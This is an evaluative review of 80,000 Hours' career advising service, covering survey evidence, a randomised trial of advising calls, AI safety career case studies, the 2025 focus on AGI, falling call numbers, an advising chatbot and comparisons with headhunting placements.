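The main new evidence about careers in this period came from the 2022 user survey, which had 2,138 respondents. About half (1,021) said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff identified 266 CBPCs from their answers. The number of people who changed course because of 80,000 Hours is between about 80, if every case was exactly at the 30% threshold, and 266, if every case was certain. Staff judged 19 of the cases to be the most impressive examples of counterfactual impact and another 69 to be moderately impressive. The other two-thirds were weaker, either because the organisation had made less difference or because the new career looked less promising.

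The survey provides little evidence in favor of advising in particular. People with CBPCs most often named the website as the most important influence on the change. But the website had 4.6 million visits in 2022, while the advisers made 1,423 calls, so the website could easily rank first even if a typical call had far more influence than a typical visit.

Dividing credit between organisations also remained difficult. In a summary of the survey for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents said the centre had also influenced their career plans. When asked which organisation or resource had influenced them most, 61% chose 80,000 Hours and 7% chose the centre. These figures probably overstate 80,000 Hours' influence, since people who had found its work useful were more likely to answer its survey. A coding error also hid 14 important questions from many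 respondents, and staff had to email them afterwards for the missing answers.

Twenty-six people, or 1%, said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact. They mostly described becoming demoralised or choosing a career that suited them badly. During 2021–2022, the organisation learned of a call from before 2019 in which an adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person being advised published the research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help others develop dangerous technologies. One such case could outweigh many good plan changes, and a count of CBPCs would not include it.

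### A randomised study of similar calls

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work helping animals, ran a randomised trial of one-hour calls similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours. It registered its plans in advance and divided 134 applicants at random. It invited 68 to a call, and 62 took one. It emailed the other 66 to apologise that it could not offer them a call. Six months after they applied, it sent everyone a survey about their career plans, their attitudes and what they had done since.

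The people invited to a call scored higher on most of the measures, although the calls had little effect on attitudes and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. The charity treated the results as tentative evidence that calls help. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. This is unsurprising because the study was small. Even if everyone had answered the second survey, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect to expect from an hour's conversation.

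Many people did not answer, and more of them were in the group without calls. David Reinstein, who had given the charity feedback on the study, considered this a serious problem. People who found their call useful may have been more willing to reply, which would make the calls look better than they were. The calls could also look worse than they were if the people without calls who replied were mostly those whose careers were going well. Reinstein noted that the people who replied in each group also differed in characteristics that a call could not have changed. He thought this made it hard to be confident that the calls had any effect.

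To make up for the missing answers, the charity looked up the applicants on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied and compared their jobs with the ones they had held before. The results looked promising for the calls, and they did not depend on who replied or on what people wanted to tell an adviser. But judging which jobs were better was subjective, and a year is a short time for a career change. Reinstein recommended following people for longer and having someone rate their jobs without knowing who had been offered a call.

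The study makes it more plausible that 80,000 Hours' calls help people, but it provides little evidence of how much. Its applicants wanted to work on animal welfare, and the charity invited half of them by lottery, whereas 80,000 Hours picked the people it expected to help most. More importantly, 80,000 Hours expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional careers. If one call in 50 leads to a top plan change, 62 calls would produce about one, and average survey scores after six months would barely reflect it.

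By 2022, 80,000 Hours could have run a much larger trial. With more than 5,600 applications, it could have chosen by lottery among 600 borderline applicants and still filled most of its places with the people it most wanted to advise. A trial of that size would have had a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of people who change careers. It would have shown whether the calls added in the expansion were leading people to change careers, though it would not have measured the rare top plan changes or the effect on the strongest applicants.

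## Advising for AI safety careers, up to 2026

In 2015, 80,000 Hours concluded that AI safety was short of technical researchers. It published a guide to the career and used a form on its website to find readers who wanted to pursue it. By the end of 2016 it had found 46 people who had studied a relevant technical subject, were worried about threats to humanity's survival, wanted to do this work and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. Staff offered them one-on-one advice, set up an online group and found a machine-learning researcher to mentor them. 80,000 Hours knew of two who had taken jobs, one who had joined a leading AI company because of 80,000 Hours and another who had joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

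The 46 people hoped to enter the field, so only the two jobs are evidence of entry. Two out of 46 is a small share, but many of the others probably needed more training first, and a count after a year or so would miss them. The advice also came with the guide, the group and the mentor, so its own effect can't be separated from theirs. AI was still a small part of the organisation's results at the time. Of the 32 plan changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 in 2015 and 2016, two were moves into AI safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study in machine learning. Half of the 32 were moves to effective altruist organisations.

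In 2018 the organisation tried specialist advising. Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive in 2024, advised 46 people on careers in AI policy. The idea was that experienced people could make more valuable changes, but a generalist would struggle to advise them. Bowerman also asked 134 people in the community what kept them out of AI policy. The most common answer was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. Either an adviser or an article can supply information about options, and Bowerman wrote an article to do so.

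80,000 Hours estimated that specialist advising produced 0.3 IASPC points per hour with the original weights and 0.7 with the updated ones, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for regular advising. The two specialist figures can't both be right, because the updated weights raised the value of any change recorded that year by at most half, which would lift 0.3 only to about 0.5. If 0.5 is closer to the truth than 0.7, the advantage over regular advising is small, and one person's career could account for it. 80,000 Hours thought it was too early to tell, but guessed that specialist advising was between about as good as regular advising and a fair bit better.

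In the same year, 80,000 Hours raised its bar for recommending technical AI research, and fewer people changed their plans in that direction as a result. The number of people who enter AI safety is therefore a flawed measure of advising. It falls when an adviser talks someone out of an unsuitable machine-learning PhD, even though that may do the person a lot of good.

### What advising added in individual cases

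In 2016, Zac Kenton was studying for a doctorate in theoretical physics and planned to stay in academia. He discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours' online career guide, joined Giving What We Can, got involved in the community and decided to move towards AI safety. He took a job at ASI, a data science company where some colleagues shared his interest in AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, he had an advising session while he was there, and staff introduced him to several AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning and apply for jobs. He became a postdoc at Oxford and now works at DeepMind. In a testimonial in 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, Kenton says the introductions played a big part in his getting an internship at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal, and that 80,000 Hours also helped him win a research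 grant.

Kenton might well have stayed in physics without the website, but he had already decided to enter AI safety before the advising session and would probably have tried to do so without it. He also had other ways into the field. In its 2016 review, 80,000 Hours described ASI as run by members of the effective altruism community who wanted to reduce existential risks, and the company planned to help train safety researchers. The session most likely helped Kenton enter the field sooner or start in a better position. In 2019, 80,000 Hours decided that it had been overvaluing speed-ups like this.

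Carina Prunkl had a doctorate from Oxford in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. Reading 80,000 Hours' research introduced her to AI governance, the study of how society should manage AI, and led her to apply for advising. The adviser deepened her understanding of effective altruism and pointed her to the research scholars programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. The programme accepted her, and she went on to work there on the ethics and governance of AI. She could have found the programme herself, since the institute was part of Oxford, but as a philosopher of physics she had no particular reason to look there.

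80,000 Hours didn't publish an estimate of what Kenton or Prunkl would have done otherwise. It did publish one for Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who had committed to reducing existential risk before he applied for advice in 2017. Staff discussed degrees abroad with him and introduced him to people applying for them. He started a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought there was less than a 50% chance he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he would probably have been taking a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or still working in government, with the same long-term aim. So even when advice changes someone's next step, much of their career might have gone in the same direction anyway.

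Ben Garfinkel's case is stronger evidence that a conversation can change someone's direction. He was about to graduate from Yale, had no firm plan and was sceptical about risks from AI. Rob Wiblin, a staff member, met him at an event and talked to him over dinner. Wiblin then offered him advice, introduced him to a researcher and suggested he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI. Garfinkel got an internship through this contact and then joined a research project at Yale on the politics of AI. 80,000 Hours thought it very unlikely that he would otherwise have been in those roles, but accepted that someone else might have persuaded him later, since he already knew people in effective altruism. He hadn't applied for advice before he met Wiblin, so his case is more relevant to approaching promising people than to choosing among applicants.

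Two stories that 80,000 Hours published later also involve advising. Neel Nanda had read about AI risk for years, but didn't know how to use his career to reduce it, or whether he wanted to. Towards the end of his maths degree at Cambridge, he was considering quantitative finance or a master's. 80,000 Hours reports that a call made AI safety feel like a real option to him. Staff introduced him to researchers and helped him find an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also interned at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, worked at Anthropic and on his own, and joined DeepMind in 2022. He spoke to the team three times. The call probably mattered more to Nanda than to Kenton, because Nanda was still undecided. But the internships also helped convince him, and only one of the three came through 80,000 Hours.

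80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* describes a computer science student who found the website, read *Superintelligence* and then discussed with an adviser whether the long-term effects of AI should influence his career. He took an internship at MILA, but later considered leaving it and postponing his PhD to start a robotics company with a friend. After a last-minute call with an adviser, he decided to stay in research. He finished the PhD and joined Anthropic in 2022. If that call was decisive, it kept him on a path he had already chosen, an effect that a count of changed plans can easily miss.

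In a testimonial on the 80,000 Hours site, Rosie Campbell says she found a job as assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI as a direct result of advising.

Together, these cases are good evidence that advisers can help people into AI safety, especially by making introductions and pointing out specific openings. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because 80,000 Hours chose them for publication. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it added five career stories to its site, including Nanda's and Perez's, while its advisers made more than 2,800 calls in 2023 and 2024 alone.

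### The 2025 change of strategy

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also covered many others. In early 2025 it decided to focus its new work on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. 80,000 Hours (2025) explained that it considered AGI plausible by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled.

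The decision changed advising less than the website or the podcast, because advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk. Huon Porteous, who took over the advising team that year, wrote that the team would still talk to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants who were not mainly interested in AI. The team also began to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offer them calls. Some of these people may, like Garfinkel, have no plan to enter the field until someone talks to them, while others may be so well qualified and close to the field that they would have joined it within months even without a call.

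A reader named Rocky objected that 80,000 Hours was giving up a trusted careers service that covered many causes, had been built up over 13 years, and would be hard for the effective altruism community to replace. Rocky thought that smaller projects couldn't fill the gap in the short term, and wanted the work on AGI to have a separate name and organisation. A member of staff replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website, but still had to decide what to do with its existing staff and site. They accepted that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience, and that this might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI, and said that the older material would stay online. That is a better answer for the website than for advising, because keeping an old article about nuclear weapons online takes few resources, while advisers can't give the same hour to two people.

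Many people had heard about the service from organisers of local effective altruism groups, and one organiser asked whether to keep recommending it to students. Porteous answered that the form takes about ten minutes and has only two substantive questions: which problems seem most pressing and which careers the person is considering. He thought these were worth answering even for someone who would be turned down. But he acknowledged that rejection can do harm. 80,000 Hours had rejected him too when he was running a student group, and he suspected that rejections in general had slowed his career substantially. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Groups Team, which supports organisers, suggested that people unsure whether their plans were close enough to AI should still apply, but be warned that they were more likely to be rejected.

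Organisers could also refer people to other advising services. *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* announced that another provider was offering calls about a range of causes. That provider's staff described 80,000 Hours' help as instrumental. Such services partly make up for the narrower focus, but 80,000 Hours hasn't published figures on how many of the people it turns away use them.

### Fewer calls and an AI adviser

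Applications kept rising after 2022, while the number of calls levelled off and then fell. The figures come from 80,000 Hours:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| Average usefulness rating (out of 7) | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that a higher bar for applicants had reduced the number of calls by about 20%. It said it had raised the bar partly because it was short of staff. Calls had already fallen by 13% in 2024, before it announced its new strategy of focusing on AGI, so that strategy is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. It also expected to make around 1,400 calls in 2025, but a 20% cut from the 2023 total would leave only about 1,200. Perhaps it expected calls from its new outreach to make up the difference.

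The 2026 target was closer to the lower figure. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that four advisers all met their targets for the last quarter of 2025 and aimed to make roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026. The team had also signed on one new adviser. In May, Koehler (2026) described staff capacity as one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks, and 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) advertised for up to three more advisers, who would each have 10 to 12 conversations a week. Over 44 working weeks, that is 440 to 530 calls a year for each adviser, while the early 2026 target implies about 300. Between those two rates, three new advisers could add roughly 900 to 1,600 calls a year. The advertisement also asked for people whom specialists in AI safety, AI policy or biosecurity would take seriously, reviving part of the idea that Bowerman tested in 2018. In September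 2026, the 80,000 Hours advising page listed four advisers.

Meanwhile, the organisation automated part of the service. In late 2025 it launched a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that gives career advice and helps people prepare for calls and look for jobs. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* presented the chatbot as the first step for new users and a human adviser as the second. Software also helps staff review applications for human advising, and can decide alone when staff are highly confident they would agree with its decision.

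Anyone can use the chatbot without applying. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* that it runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, searches the job board and remembers what users tell it. The developers test whether it gives empty encouragement to people who rightly doubt that they are ready for a job. Addison had still seen it write poorly calibrated statements, and recommended discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

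An evaluation of human advising would now have to measure what a call adds to the chatbot's advice. In 2018, applicants whom 80,000 Hours turned down had the website and whatever help they could find elsewhere. In 2026, applicants who are turned down can also get hours of personal advice from an AI model. Judging by the cases of Kenton and Nanda, a call might mainly add introductions to people in the field.

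### Placements and usefulness ratings

80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023, two years after pausing it. 80,000 Hours explained that it now knew about the careers of more people and that there were more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security. It also thought that transformative AI was likely to come sooner, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. The headhunters give employers lists of candidates, and they can find out afterwards whom the employers hired. The job board team also tracks placements, the jobs and other opportunities that people find through the board. Advising has no published equivalent:

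| Service | Published results | Evidence about what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Job board | 142 known placements in 2024; about 181 more from a later survey of 91 organisations | People found the opening on the board, but might have found it elsewhere |
| Headhunting | 24 known placements from 491 searches between 2023 and the 2025 review | In the 15 cases from 2025, the employer wasn't already considering the person, who hadn't applied by another route |
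| Advising | 1,317 calls in 2024, with an average rating of 6.03 out of 7 | No published estimate for calls since 2019 |

Placements are better evidence than ratings, but they still need careful interpretation. The job board's figures include volunteer projects and grants, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times the number it knows of. It wrote that the roles in the 15 headhunting cases likely wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but its evidence supports only the weaker claim that the employers wouldn't have found those particular people. If an employer would have hired someone else, the benefit is only the difference between what the two candidates would achieve in the role, minus whatever the person hired would have achieved in another job.

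By a rough estimate, advising would match headhunting per hour spent if one in every 16 to 40 people advised took a similarly valuable job because of the advice. Headhunting led to about one known placement for every 20 searches, and a search by hand took two to five hours, so each placement took roughly 40 to 100 hours. Advising took about 2.6 hours per person in 2018. The required share is probably higher, because many of the searches in 2025 were automated and needed as little as five minutes of staff time.

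Headhunting has continued to grow. De Santis (2026) reported in August that it had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, and that the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the last quarter. About half of the people employers hired for these roles had never been in the team's database of more than 16,000 candidates.

No later source up to September 2026 gives placements or a counterfactual estimate for advising. The 80,000 Hours advising page shows the logos of ten employers of people it has advised, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Safety Institute, but not how many work at each or whether they would be there anyway. The lack of figures doesn't mean that advising leads to few jobs. Advisers often suggest vacancies, so some of their successes may appear in the job board's figures, and the headhunters' database presumably includes many people who have had a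 call. An adviser's influence can also come years before the job does, which makes it harder to trace than a headhunter's. In its May 2026 advertisement, 80,000 Hours listed impact evaluation, including analyses of "whether advising is working", among the projects a new adviser could take on.

The closest thing to a recent result is a figure on the 80,000 Hours advising page that 76% of people said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. The organisation doesn't say how many people answered or how large the changes were. For every four people in the 2022 user survey who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, staff found only about one criteria-based plan change. If the gap is similar among people who have had advising, far fewer than 76% would have changed jobs or courses because of it.

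Usefulness ratings measure career outcomes even less directly. Someone who has already decided to work on AI safety may give a friendly call 7 out of 7 even if it changes nothing. A caller may also give only a 4 after an adviser talks them out of an unsuitable PhD, even if they end up much better off. The average rating also depends on who gets a call. It rose from 5.91 to 6.03 in 2024, when advisers accepted a smaller share of applicants, so they may have chosen people who were easier to help rather than given better advice.

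The chatbot's ratings illustrate the problem. Addison and colleagues report an average of 6.0 out of 7 from 911 responses, almost the same as the average for human advisers in 2024. But the two groups of users differ, and the chatbot asks for a rating only after its fourth message, by which time some dissatisfied users will have left. Even a fair comparison of ratings wouldn't show whether the chatbot is as good as a human adviser at helping people get jobs in AI safety.
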